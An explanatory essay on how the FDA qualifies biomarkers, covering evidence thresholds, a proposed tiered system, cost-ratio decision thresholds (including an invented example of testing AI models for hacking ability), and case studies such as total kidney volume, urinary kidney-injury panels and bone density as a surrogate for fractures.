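A biomarker can have a firm statistical link to an outcome and still be useless for making decisions. This is a central point in the advice of a statistics working group formed after the 2015 symposium, with members from the FDA, the National Institutes of Health, C-Path and drug companies. *Perspectives on statistical strategies for the regulatory biomarker qualification process* (Hendrix, Mogg and colleagues, 2021) describes the group's approach, which has no official standing.

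They divide the work into six steps. A developer drafts a statement of use, gathers the existing evidence, and looks for further data or stored samples that could fill the gaps. The developer then analyses the link between the biomarker and the outcome, quantifies the benefits and risks of relying on the biomarker, and finalises the statement of use. In practice, the developer may have to return to an earlier step if a problem arises.

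The difference between a link and a useful test appears in the fourth step. Suppose that people with a high level of some protein are more likely to have a kidney injury. For every possible cutoff, researchers can plot the share of injured people it flags against the share of uninjured people it flags by mistake. The area under this curve is the probability that a randomly chosen injured person has a higher level than a randomly chosen uninjured person. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance. In a very large study, an area of 0.55 might differ from 0.5 by more than chance could explain, which would establish a link. But no cutoff would separate the two groups well enough to decide who should stop taking a drug.

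Hendrix and colleagues want developers to show that at least one cutoff, or other decision rule, is good enough for the intended use. For a test for drug-induced injury, they ask whether enough of the people it flags are injured and enough of the people it clears are unharmed. The developer should then test the cutoff on independent data, because a cutoff nearly always performs better on the data used to choose it.

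How much new data developers must collect depends on how much already exists. Existing data were sufficient for total kidney volume, which helps companies choose trial participants whose inherited kidney disease is likely to progress. The developers of a panel of urine biomarkers meant to detect drug-induced injury early in healthy volunteers needed more data, so they planned two prospective studies.

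The developers of the urine panel also had no good standard to compare it with, since serum creatinine misses too many injuries. They decided to test whether the panel could identify people who had taken drugs known to damage the kidneys. Exposure is an imperfect substitute for injury, because some people take a toxic drug without being harmed. But the developers specified the hypotheses and the rule for a positive result before the studies, and the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted the analysis plan.

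Regulators don't always include a cutoff in the final decision. Total kidney volume's developer proposed several, but the FDA left them out of its qualification guidance. *Biomarkers in Medicines Development* describes a European case in which regulators qualified proteins in spinal fluid for choosing participants in Alzheimer's trials. They described the qualifying result as "high tau and low Aβ1-42" without making clear what counted as high or low. Companies and researchers later used the proteins to select participants in 26 trials, but only six followed the qualified use. The lack of clear cutoffs may have contributed, though the other trials may have departed from the qualified use for different reasons.

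### Planning without numbers

The FDA's draft sets no numerical criteria for how strong the link between a biomarker and an outcome must be. The agency also has no formula for deciding whether a surrogate endpoint is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, according to Citeline's *‘No Simple Formula’*, which reports on a talk by Peter Stein, director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs. Some panellists at the same meeting wanted the agency to be more open about its reasoning.

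A verbal band such as "minimal" or "high" still helps a company or consortium decide whether to start developing a tool. If the use needs only minimal evidence, existing studies may be enough, whereas a high level may require a randomised trial and a second study to confirm its result. The difference could be years of work and a great deal of money.

To calculate how many participants a study needs, a developer has to know how strong a link it must show between the test's results and the outcome, and how precisely it must measure that link. A study large enough to show that a test catches most injuries may be far too small to show that it catches nearly all of them.

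An AI system for scoring liver tissue took five years to get through qualification, according to Pink Sheet. Michael Montalto, who had helped take it through the process while at PathAI, complained at a meeting on endpoints for cancer trials of long gaps between the stages and of "not really understanding what the agency would accept for validation". He was seeking approval, so his account may be partial, but the FDA's own draft also lacks these criteria.

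Past decisions could partly fill the gap, and BIO asked the FDA to add worked examples to its guidance. The agency publishes its reviews of qualified biomarkers. However, Hendrix and colleagues warn against treating the decisions in their examples, which predate the Cures Act, as precedents for the present procedure. Excluding decisions from before the Act leaves only three of the 11 biomarkers qualified by the start of 2026. A revised framework doesn't seem close either. The FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), which lists the drafts the agency's drug centre plans to publish during the year, doesn't include one, although the centre can also publish guidance that isn't on the list.

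Setting one accuracy cutoff for all biomarkers would be worse than setting none. Hendrix and colleagues mention an area under the curve above 0.8 as a common rule of thumb. Total kidney volume, combined with age and a measure of kidney function, had an area of 0.75 for predicting decline within one year and 0.70 within five. A cutoff of 0.8 would have excluded it, yet the FDA and the EMA both judged it good enough for choosing trial participants.

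Developers therefore need numbers for their own proposed use, which they can propose in the grid and the qualification plan. But that help comes late, because developers typically spend more than two and a half years preparing the plan. The even longer delay mentioned earlier for surrogate endpoints is based on very few cases, because *Hurry Up and Wait* (Collins, Allen and colleagues, 2025) found only five proposed surrogates among the programme's 61 projects. During those first years, when developers decide which studies to run, many have only the bands to guide them.

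### When the evidence falls short

A developer whose evidence falls short of the requirement can collect more. The cheapest source is often raw data from old trials, which researchers can reprocess in a uniform way and combine. They can also run new assays on stored blood or tissue. A new prospective study takes the most time and money, so it makes sense to look for other sources first.

The developer can also narrow the use, which the consortium calls "looping back" to the context of use. The FDA has qualified some of the biomarkers in the urine panel for monitoring safety in groups of trial participants, a more limited use than the developers first wanted. A narrower use needs less evidence because the biomarker has to work in fewer situations, or because an error would do less damage.

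But narrowing a use after seeing the results can be misleading. If a biomarker fails in the trial as a whole, a developer can usually find some subgroup in which it appears to succeed, just as a researcher who tests 20 proteins will usually find one that seems to matter. A use chosen this way needs confirmation in new data, even though it is narrower than the original.

Adding a safeguard, such as an existing test for the same injury, reduces the harm from a wrong result but leaves the evidence unchanged. Under the FDA's sliding rule, that reduction may be enough to lower the evidence requirement. However, if the new biomarker was meant to spare patients an unpleasant procedure and investigators keep the procedure as a precaution, patients lose that benefit while the precaution lasts.

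The FDA also suggests qualifying a biomarker for a limited use first and widening the use later. In its example, a biomarker starts as a guide to dosing and becomes an endpoint. This works only if the early trials collect the data needed to support the wider use. A company that measures a biomarker for a few weeks to choose a dose will learn how the biomarker responds to the drug, but not whether that response predicts longer survival. Companies may also be reluctant to collect such data. Montalto said trial teams worry about including an exploratory biomarker because the results could be used against them.

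The procedure for widening a use is also unclear. In 2019, BIO asked whether a company could build on an existing context of use or would have to make a separate submission. Seven years later, Friends of Cancer Research found it was still unclear how to request a wider use, and reported that developers may have to repeat much of the qualification process. Its working group wants the FDA to accept a smaller evidence package that adds to the earlier one. It also suggests that developers list the extensions they expect to seek, and the evidence each would need, when they first apply. Medical device makers can already plan changes in advance in a similar way.

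If a laboratory replaces its assay for a gene with a newer one but still uses the results for the same purpose, it may have to show again that the measurement is accurate, though the evidence linking the gene to patients' outcomes may still hold.

### Four tiers of recognition

The working group's most ambitious proposal is to replace what it calls the FDA's "all-or-nothing" decision with the four tiers mentioned earlier. At a briefing on 9 June 2026, group member Lauren Oliva of the drug company Biogen said the present system puts "all of your eggs" in one basket, according to Pink Sheet's *Tiered, Risk-Based Approach Could Increase US FDA Biomarker Qualification Utility*.

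The FDA gives developers some earlier signals by reviewing the letter of intent and the qualification plan, and sometimes by issuing letters of support for biomarkers. But none of these is formal acceptance, and even a limited use needs its own complete package.

| Proposed tier | What the developer would show | What companies could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool validation | The test measures the biomarker accurately and repeatably | Use the test to collect data in trials |
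| 2. Exploratory recognition | The biomarker is biologically plausible, with some early clinical evidence | Explore hypotheses and guide further development |
| 3. Development qualification | The biomarker is associated with the outcome, often with support from earlier use | Use it for low or moderate risks in many drug programmes, or for higher risks within a specific one |
| 4. Full qualification | Analytical and clinical evidence is strong enough for consistent use | Use it in many programmes, including as a surrogate endpoint |

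A developer could enter at whichever tier its evidence supported and stay there. The amount of evidence required within a tier would depend on how new the biomarker was, what was already known about it, and how regulators would use it.

The first tier would separate the assay from what its measurements mean. Rasika Kalamegham of Genentech, another member of the group, argued at the briefing that this would suit how people develop biomarkers, because the companies that build tests seldom have the clinical expertise to show what the results mean. A technology company could get its test recognised and leave the clinical work to others. Changing the assay would also be less likely to reopen questions about the biomarker itself.

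The third tier is more questionable. The group wants the FDA to count earlier regulatory use as part of the evidence, including use in an accelerated approval, which can rest on a surrogate that is only reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The FDA may have accepted that surrogate under considerable uncertainty because patients had few alternatives. If that decision counted in the biomarker's favour, the biomarker could gain status before anyone had confirmed that patients benefited. Confirmatory results from the earlier programme would be much better evidence than the approval alone.

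The FDA could make some of the smaller changes itself, such as explaining how to widen a context of use. Formal tiers would require Congress to amend section 507, which defines qualification as one determination for a stated context of use and sets out the sequence of letter, plan and full package. The group wants the law to allow recognition in stages, different evidence for different levels of risk, and entry at more than one point. Its proposal would leave the FDA to set the evidence threshold for each tier, so developers would still depend on the agency for the criteria missing from its 2018 draft.

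## Calculating how accurate a test must be

A developer who is willing to quantify the harm of being wrong can calculate the missing criteria. When nobody has those numbers, the Biomarkers Consortium's bands are a rough substitute for the calculation.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, people should want much more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner didn't calculate how much more, but decision theory provides a way to do so.

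### The cost-ratio threshold

Suppose a developer has tested a new AI model for hacking ability and must decide whether to release it. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, given the test result and everything else the developer knows. Let C(false clearance) be the loss from releasing a dangerous model rather than withholding it, and C(false alarm) the loss from withholding a safe model rather than releasing it. Both losses include harm to other people as well as to the developer.

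The expected cost of releasing the model is p × C(false clearance). The expected cost of withholding it is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Withholding is better when the first of these is larger than the second, which can be rearranged as:

**Withhold if p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(false clearance))**

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a false clearance is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%. Only this ratio matters, so the developer doesn't have to put a dollar value on a cyberattack.

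Doctors can use the same formula to decide whether to treat someone who may not be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic version, in which a doctor treats when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick person and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. If withholding a model replaces treatment, B is the harm from a false clearance, H is the harm from a false alarm, and the two formulas are identical.

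Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against using the classic formula when doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent, because the formula then counts that outcome twice. An AI developer could make a similar mistake. If "dangerous" means that the model will lead to a serious attack, p already includes the chance that criminals will misuse it. The developer shouldn't then lower its estimate of the harm from a false clearance on the grounds that an attack may never happen.

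### An invented hacking test

Suppose 100 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, so each model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before any testing, called the prior probability. The developer has a test with a specificity of 80%, meaning it clears 80% of the safe models. Its sensitivity is the share of dangerous models it flags. A false clearance is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so the developer should release a model only if its chance of being dangerous is at most 1%.

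Without a test, the developer should withhold every model, since the 10% risk is far above the 1% threshold. The test is therefore useful only if a pass lowers the risk to 1% or less.

Suppose the test's sensitivity is 90%. It passes 10 of the 100 dangerous models and 720 of the 900 safe ones, so a model that passes has a 10/730, or 1.4%, chance of being dangerous. That is about a seventh of the risk before the test, but a pass still doesn't justify release.

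To bring the risk down to 1%, the test can let through at most one dangerous model for every 99 safe ones. Since 720 safe models pass, it can miss about 7.3 of the 100 dangerous models, which requires a sensitivity of about 92.7%. If a false clearance is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the test can miss only about 0.7 of the 100, which requires a sensitivity of about 99.3%.

The general rule is:

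**Highest acceptable miss rate = specificity × (prior odds that the model is safe) × C(false alarm) / C(false clearance)**

In the first case, that is 0.8 × 9 × 1/99, or 7.3%.

Specificity matters because a pass is weaker evidence of safety when the test also fails many safe models. In its 2018 draft, the FDA notes that developers can choose a biomarker's cutoff to favour either sensitivity or specificity, depending on the benefits and risks of the decision. But favouring sensitivity may reduce the risk less than expected. Suppose the developer lowers the score at which a model counts as dangerous, raising sensitivity from 90% to 95% but reducing specificity from 80% to 50%. Only 5 dangerous models now pass, but only 450 safe ones do, so the risk after a pass is still 1.1%. The developer also withholds 450 safe models instead of 180.

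The calculation can also be reversed to find how much worse than a false alarm a developer treats a false clearance as being. With the original cutoff, 72 safe models pass for every dangerous one. A developer who releases models because they pass is acting as if a false clearance is no more than 72 times as bad as a false alarm. Critics who think the true ratio is in the thousands can then dispute that specific number.

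### How many dangerous models it takes to prove it

A developer must also show that the test is sensitive enough. The direct way is to run it on models already known to be dangerous, called reference models, and count how many it flags. There may not be enough reference models to do this.

If a test's sensitivity is s, the chance that it flags all of n independent dangerous models is sⁿ. A test with 92.7% sensitivity has just under a 5% chance of flagging 40 out of 40, so if a test flags all 40, the developer can be 95% confident that its sensitivity is at least 92.7%. To show 99.3% sensitivity with the same confidence, the developer would need the test to flag about 415 out of 415. When the required sensitivity is this high, the number of models needed is roughly three divided by the highest acceptable miss rate, so a tenfold rise in the cost ratio means about ten times as many models.

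These numbers are minimums because they allow no misses. If the test misses one model, the developer needs 64 models in the first case and 657 in the second. The test's true sensitivity must also be higher than the required level for the test to have a good chance of passing. Even if its true sensitivity is 98%, it will flag all 40 of 40 models only 45% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the test's result on each model is independent of its results on the others, which may not hold for related models. Suppose a developer makes the 40 reference models by training five slightly different versions of each of eight base models. All five versions may have learned the same hacking techniques and fail the same tasks for the same reason. If the test always catches or misses all five together, the developer has eight independent cases rather than 40. Flagging all 40 models would then show,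 with 95% confidence, only that the test's sensitivity is at least about 69%. If the versions differ somewhat, the evidence is equivalent to more than eight independent cases but fewer than 40.

Reference models can be unsuitable even if they are independent. Hendrix and colleagues point out that a biomarker's sensitivity often depends on the patients, including how advanced their disease is. Similarly, if all the reference models are highly skilled at hacking, the developer learns little about how often the test misses a model that is only just dangerous.

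### When a screening test comes first

A developer can save money by screening every model with a quick test, then giving a fuller test only to the models that the screen flags. Suppose the screen has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, as in the earlier example, the fuller test has 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and the two tests make their errors independently.

If models that pass the screen get no further testing, the 10 dangerous models that the screen misses will proceed to release. The full test then misses an average of 4.5 of the 90 that the screen flagged, so the two tests together catch 85.5% of the dangerous models, fewer than either would catch alone. Even a perfect full test would raise this only to 90%.

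The developer could instead run both tests on every model and withhold any model that either test flags. The full test would then catch 9.5 of the 10 models that the screen missed, so the two tests together would have a sensitivity of 99.5%.

| Procedure | Dangerous models released (of 100) | Safe models withheld (of 900) | Risk among released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pass on the screen ends testing | 14.5 | 36 | 1.7% |
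| Every model takes both tests, and either can block release | 0.5 | 324 | 0.09% |

The second procedure meets the 0.1% threshold that applies when a false clearance is 999 times as harmful as withholding a safe model, although neither test comes close to meeting it alone. But the developer withholds nine times as many safe models.

That result depends heavily on the tests making different mistakes. If both tests give the models the same poor hacking tools, a dangerous model that needs better tools may pass both. In the worst case, the five dangerous models that the full test misses are all among the ten that the screen misses. The risk among released models would then be about 0.9% (assuming errors on safe models are still independent), which meets the 1% threshold but not the 0.1% one.

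If passing a screen ends testing, the screen therefore has to be as sensitive as the release decision requires. It can be less sensitive if later tests catch what it misses.

### How much the answer depends on the prior and the costs

The 10% prior and the cost ratio of 99 are invented, and changing them has a large effect on the sensitivity the test needs. The table shows that sensitivity at a specificity of 80%, and the number of independent dangerous models the test would have to flag without a miss.

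| Prior probability of danger | False clearance 99 times as costly | False clearance 999 times as costly |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60.4% (6 models) | 96.1% (75 models) |
| 10% | 92.7% (40 models) | 99.3% (415 models) |
| 30% | 98.1% (158 models) | 99.8% (1,602 models) |
| 50% | 99.2% (370 models) | 99.9% (3,740 models) |

The number of models needed ranges from 6 to 3,740, though the decision is the same in every case. If a false clearance were only 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 10%, and a developer with a 10% prior could release the model without testing it.

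A developer might base the prior on how earlier models performed, or on the abilities of similar models already in use. But a new model may be much more capable than earlier ones, and a developer who wants to release it has reason to choose a low prior. Someone else could choose a high prior and reach the opposite decision from the same test result.

The prior also determines whether a test is worth running. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) calculated two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the lower one, a doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above the higher one, the doctor should treat without testing. A test is useful only between the two, where its result can change the decision.

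For the hacking test with 90% sensitivity, at a cost ratio of 99, the two thresholds are priors of about 0.2% and 7.5%. Below 0.2%, even a flagged model has less than a 1% chance of being dangerous, so the developer would release it anyway. Above 7.5%, even a model that passes is too risky to release. The test would therefore help a developer with a 5% prior but not, by itself, one with a 10% prior. Including the cost of running the test would narrow this range.

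If a false clearance becomes ten times as harmful while the prior and specificity stay fixed, the acceptable miss rate falls to a tenth of what it was. This ratio is the same for any prior, so people who can't agree on how sensitive a test should be can still agree on how much stricter the standard should become as the stakes rise.

### Who should choose the threshold

Rudner concluded that scientists have to make value judgements as part of their work. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, instead concluded from the same problem that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all.

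Jeffrey considered the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. A doctor inoculating children needs to be more confident of this than a vet inoculating pet monkeys. Nothing in the hypothesis indicates who will get the vaccine, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects it can't serve both, and applying the doctor's standard to everyone would be stricter than the vet needs. Jeffrey thought the scientist should report the probability that the vaccine is safe and let the doctor and the vet each decide whether to use it.

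Rudner had already answered a version of this argument. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 98% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 98%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, and conceded that those difficulties might be fatal to it.

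The sample sizes for the hacking test partly support Rudner's objection. The developer needs 40 models if it chooses 95% confidence, but 22 at 80% and 61 at 99%. If it wants only to minimise the expected cost, and starts by treating every possible sensitivity as equally likely, it needs just 12. An evaluator who reports that the test's sensitivity is "at least 92.7%" has therefore chosen how much caution is appropriate. Reporting that the test flagged 40 out of 40 models, and describing those models, leaves more of that choice to the decision-makers, though not all of it, because somebody had to decide which models counted as dangerous.

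Jeffrey also allowed for a scientist to make a separate decision about each use of a hypothesis, which is close to how the FDA qualifies biomarkers.

### Error rates for drug trials

A drug trial normally has to be designed so that a useless drug would appear to work no more than 2.5% of the time. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what this error rate should be to minimise the expected harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few good treatments, they found that the best rate was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%. If their estimates of harm are right, the usual standard is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lax for prostate cancer.

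An earlier working paper by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, explains how the harm from each kind of wrong decision was estimated. They rated the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, using US data on deaths and disability, and used this rating as the harm per patient of rejecting a drug that works. For the harm of approving a useless drug, they used 0.07 for every disease, based on the average severity of adverse effects from medical treatment. They also counted harm during the trial, when some patients may take a useless drug and everyone else has to wait for a good one.

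| Disease | Severity | Best error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| Leukaemia | 0.21 | 6.4% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The severity of the disease also affects the size of the trial. The best trial for a pancreatic cancer drug has 1,027 patients in each group, compared with 2,414 for prostate cancer, partly because a delay does more harm when patients are dying quickly.

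These results also depend on the prior. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that half of all drugs entering such trials work. If 60% of pancreatic cancer drugs work, the best false-positive rate rises from 27.9% to 51.2%, so a useless drug would pass the trial about half the time.

The cost-ratio threshold suggests another reason for caution. On their figures, wrongly rejecting a pancreatic cancer drug is about ten times as bad as wrongly approving one (0.71 against 0.07). A regulator should then reject a drug only if the chance that it is useless is more than 0.71/(0.71 + 0.07), or 91%. About 22% of approved drugs would be useless overall, but a drug that barely passed its trial would have roughly a nine in ten chance of being useless. If that seems unacceptable, the most likely explanation is that 0.07 is too low. It covers side effects, but not the money spent on a useless drug or the harm to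 patients who take it instead of something better.

The FDA now allows for this kind of reasoning in a draft, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), which describes several ways to set the standard for a trial's success. One is to minimise the expected loss from approving drugs that don't work and rejecting drugs that do, and the agency says that companies might consider how serious the disease is and what other treatments are available. Another is to calculate the probability that the drug is ineffective, say 2%, and decide whether that is small enough in the circumstances. The draft covers clinical trials rather than biomarkers, and it doesn't specify how large the losses should be.

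## What evidence was accepted for biomarkers at low, middle and high stakes

Regulators seldom calculate an acceptable error rate for a biomarker in this way. But they publish reviews and letters that record what data a developer submitted, what weaknesses the reviewers found and what limits they set on the biomarker's use. We can use these to compare the evidence the FDA accepted when a wrong result would mostly waste money, when it could injure a volunteer, and when it could put a useless drug on the market.

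### Kidney volume for choosing trial participants

Autosomal dominant polycystic kidney disease is an inherited illness in which cysts slowly enlarge the kidneys. The kidneys may take decades to fail, so few patients get much worse during a trial of ordinary length, which makes it hard to tell whether a drug helps. The FDA qualified total kidney volume, measured on a scan before treatment, to help companies enrol patients who are likely to decline sooner.

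The FDA's *Biomarker Qualification Review for Total Kidney Volume* contains enough figures to estimate the consequences of selecting patients by kidney volume if it predicted nothing. Suppose a company needs 100 untreated patients to lose 30% of their kidney function within three years. If it selects patients by age and current kidney function, it has to screen about 1,300 people and enrol about 1,105. If it also requires a kidney volume above one litre, it can enrol about 909, but it has to screen about 2,450. If kidney volume predicted nothing, about 82 of those 909 patients would lose that much function instead of 100, and the trial's chance of detecting the drug's effect would fall from a planned 80% to roughly 72%. The company would have paid for many useless scans and run a weaker trial, but the error would not have led anyone to take a dangerous drug.

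The developers pooled data on 2,355 patients from three registries and two studies that followed patients over time. None of the data came from a randomised trial. Many patients lacked the necessary measurements, and the FDA's reviewers also left out young children and people whose kidneys had nearly failed, because trials would be unlikely to enrol them. That left 925 patients, 300 of whom had lost 30% of their kidney function.

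The FDA reviewers compared predictions with and without kidney volume. Including it raised the average predicted three-year risk from 15.8% to 18.4% among patients whose kidney function did decline, and lowered it from 14.0% to 12.7% among those whose function didn't. When the reviewers fitted the model on four-fifths of the patients and tested it on the rest, they called the gain "seemingly modest". They then checked the result on a separate dataset, which supported it. They couldn't say whether kidney volume predicts complete kidney failure over the length of a trial, because only 12 patients in their analysis had reached it within three years.

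The European Medicines Agency accepted the biomarker for the same purpose, although its *Total Kidney Volume (TKV) as a prognostic biomarker* (2015) says the database "leaves some questions open" about how efficiently the biomarker would select patients. The FDA's conditions were light. Companies should enrol patients aged 12 or over, standardise their scans, and use the volume together with age and kidney function, according to RAPS's *Total Kidney Volume Qualified as a Biomarker by FDA*.

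### Kidney-injury markers in rats

The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium, a group of drug companies that C-Path coordinates, asked the FDA in 2007 to accept seven proteins in urine as signs that a drug is damaging a rat's kidneys. In animal studies, researchers can also examine the kidney under a microscope, so they will usually find an injury that a urine marker misses.

*Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity* (Blank, De Felice and colleagues, 2009) describes what the consortium submitted. Three laboratories had tested each marker on five to 16 compounds known to harm the kidneys and two to nine that don't. Only two of the harmful compounds, and none of the harmless ones, had been tested in all three laboratories. Some of the markers detected kidney injury better than serum creatinine did, judged against examination of the tissue under a microscope.

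This is weak evidence by the arithmetic used for the hacking test. If a marker had flagged all 16 harmful compounds, the consortium could have been 95% confident only that it flags at least 83% of such compounds. If it had stayed flat for all nine harmless ones, the consortium could have been 95% confident only that it stays flat for at least 72% of them in general. The reviewers also worried that the pathologists who examined the tissue had not always been blinded.

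The FDA accepted the markers anyway, for voluntary use alongside the standard blood tests and microscopic examination of tissue. In its *Review Submission of the Qualification of Seven Biomarkers of Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity* (2008), the agency declined to qualify them for routine monitoring of patients, and Blank and colleagues added that investigators shouldn't use them to decide when to stop raising a dose.

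Companies had hoped for markers that could do more. *Industry perspectives on biomarker qualification* (Lavezzari and Womack, 2015) reports a survey of 24 drug and biotechnology companies. Their experts most often wanted animal safety markers that could show a drug was harmless without a tissue examination. Such a marker would need to be right without tissue results to confirm it.

### The kidney panel in human volunteers

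About ten years after the rat decision, the FDA qualified a panel of six urinary proteins for early trials in healthy people. Three of the six had been among the rat markers. Investigators may use the panel when they already have reason to suspect that a drug injures the kidney's tubules. If the panel failed to detect an injury, volunteers could be given a higher dose of a drug that is already harming them.

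The human data were scarce. According to the FDA's *Qualification Decision and Executive Summary*, the developers measured the proteins twice in 76 healthy volunteers who took no drug, to learn how much the readings normally vary. They also had samples from 39 patients with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Of these, 35 had received cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug that can damage the kidneys, and 13 of the 35 had developed a kidney injury. That study was not designed to test the panel, and staff had collected urine at irregular times. Detecting all 13 injuries would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that a test catches at least 79% of such injuries.

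The FDA reviewers acknowledged that the developers had not checked the panel's thresholds on a second dataset, and that nobody knew the best time to collect a sample, which could lead to false negatives. They accepted the panel largely because investigators would keep using the standard kidney tests, so the added risk to volunteers was minimal. Their other conditions were that the doses should be unlikely to cause injury, and that animal studies of the same drug should have shown reversible damage that raises at least one of the markers.

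The FDA restricted the panel to healthy volunteers because the cancer patients' readings were outside the healthy range even before treatment. It also ruled out using the panel to monitor individuals.

The calculation helps to explain that last restriction. For each volunteer, investigators divide each protein's level by its level before treatment and take the geometric mean of the six ratios. They then take the geometric mean across everyone on the same dose. If one protein doubles in every volunteer and the others don't change, the result rises by only 12%. If all six double in one volunteer out of eight, it rises by 9%. A group result can therefore look almost normal while one person has a serious injury, and the FDA tells investigators to follow up any marked change in a single volunteer or protein.

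### What changed when the use widened to individuals

The developers later asked to use the six proteins, together with urinary albumin and total protein, to identify injury in individual trial participants with normal kidney function. These participants would no longer need to be healthy in other respects. In its *Drug Development Tool Qualification Plan Determination Letter* (2024), the FDA accepted the plan but listed 15 points for the developers to address, mostly requests for more evidence or explanation.

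The FDA reviewers' central request was for further data showing that the assays were accurate enough for a decision about one person. They agreed that the accuracy data the developers had already submitted had supported a decision about a group. Random errors partly cancel out when results are averaged across a group. For KIM-1, one of the proteins, readings of the same sample varied by up to 15.8% from one run to the next. If the errors are independent, averaging over eight people reduces an error of that size to about 5.6%, but a single participant's result has the full error.

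Other errors could add to this one. A small amount of blood in the urine could roughly double a low KIM-1 reading, and readings from frozen samples had drifted up by as much as 40% and down by as much as 60%. The reviewers asked the developers to work out whether such errors together could push a result above the threshold for injury, or hide an injury by pulling the result below it. They also asked for the sensitivity and specificity behind each threshold, evidence that the panel detects injury earlier than the standard tests, and the developers' reason for choosing 80% as the lowest acceptable specificity.

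This is the most direct test of the principle, because the six proteins stayed the same while the use became riskier. But the higher risk may not explain every request, since six years had passed, the FDA was working under a new law, and some of the requests would make sense at any level of risk. For example, the developers' own tests showed that one protein, clusterin, lasts three months in a freezer, yet they had stored some samples for up to 46 months. When the FDA asked whether anyone had analysed the risk of interference from other drugs, the developers replied that it was "unclear". The request about individual decisions, however, follows directly from the new use.

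The FDA's *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025) qualifies an enzyme called GLDH as a safety marker to help detect liver injury in people whose muscle disease or injury has already raised their transaminases, the enzymes that doctors usually measure. Here too, investigators have to use the marker alongside the standard tests. This safeguard is less protective for these patients because the standard liver tests include the transaminases, which are hard to interpret in exactly these people, but other tests, such as bilirubin, still give some protection.

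### Bone density in place of fractures

Osteoporosis weakens bones, and companies have traditionally had to show that a new drug prevents fractures. On 19 December, the FDA (2025) announced that it had qualified a substitute measure, the percentage change in hip bone density after 24 months of treatment. Companies may use it in late-stage trials in women past menopause who have osteoporosis and are at risk of a fracture. Sutter (2026) reports in *Osteoporosis Drug Development Boosted By New Bone Mineral Density Surrogate Endpoint* that it can support regular approval. If changes in density turn out to be a poor guide to fractures, women could spend years taking a drug that doesn't prevent them instead of one that does.

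*Proxy Praxis*, an article from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours better use of surrogates, describes the evidence for using bone mineral density as a surrogate endpoint in osteoporosis drug trials. Academics pooled the records of more than 150,000 participants in 50 randomised trials. Femtech Insider's *FDA Qualifies Bone Mineral Density as Surrogate Endpoint for Osteoporosis Drug Trials* (2026) gives slightly higher figures, 52 trials and 160,000 patients. For spinal fractures and for fractures elsewhere, at least one measure of density had an R² above 0.65, meaning that differences in how much the treatments raised density accounted for about two-thirds of the differences in how well they prevented fractures.

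For bone density, the number of trials matters more than the number of patients. The FDA wanted to know whether drugs that raise bone density also prevent fractures, and each trial supplies only one comparison of that kind. A single trial with 150,000 patients would have given a very precise answer about one drug but almost no evidence about other drugs. For kidney volume, by contrast, the FDA wanted to know which patients would get worse, so each patient was a separate case.

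Fluoride shows why the number of treatments matters. Bone density lost much of its credibility as a surrogate in the 1990s, when a trial found that fluoride raised it without reducing fractures. Fluoride changes the mineral in bone, making the bone denser but more brittle. The IFP article calls this an exception, because nearly all other osteoporosis drugs either slow the breakdown of bone or stimulate its growth. It also argues that today's animal studies would stop a similar drug early. That is plausible, but the pooled trials can't show whether density predicts fractures for a kind of drug that none of them tested, and the FDA's announcement doesn't limit the surrogate to particular kinds of drug.

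Relying on the surrogate also makes rare side effects easier to miss, because the trials are smaller. Trials that count fractures typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, whereas IFP expects trials that measure density to need 500 to 1,000. If 500 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate of that side effect could still be as high as 0.6%. Merck tested odanacatib in more than 16,000 women. The drug met its goals for effectiveness, but Merck abandoned it because a later analysis found more strokes. Even if the surrogate were perfect, the FDA could therefore approve a drug that a fracture trial would have stopped, unless it asked for extra safety data.

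All this took 12 years, although doctors had measured bone density for decades and the trials were already complete. Much of the delay came from finding the data and negotiating with the companies that held them, on a total budget of about $2 million. Qualification plans for surrogates took a median of 47 months to prepare, compared with 32 for all biomarkers, which also suggests that stricter evidence requirements take longer to meet, though the surrogate figure rests on very few cases. Qualification can also be slow when the stakes are lower. The FDA took nearly two years just to review the final package for GLDH.

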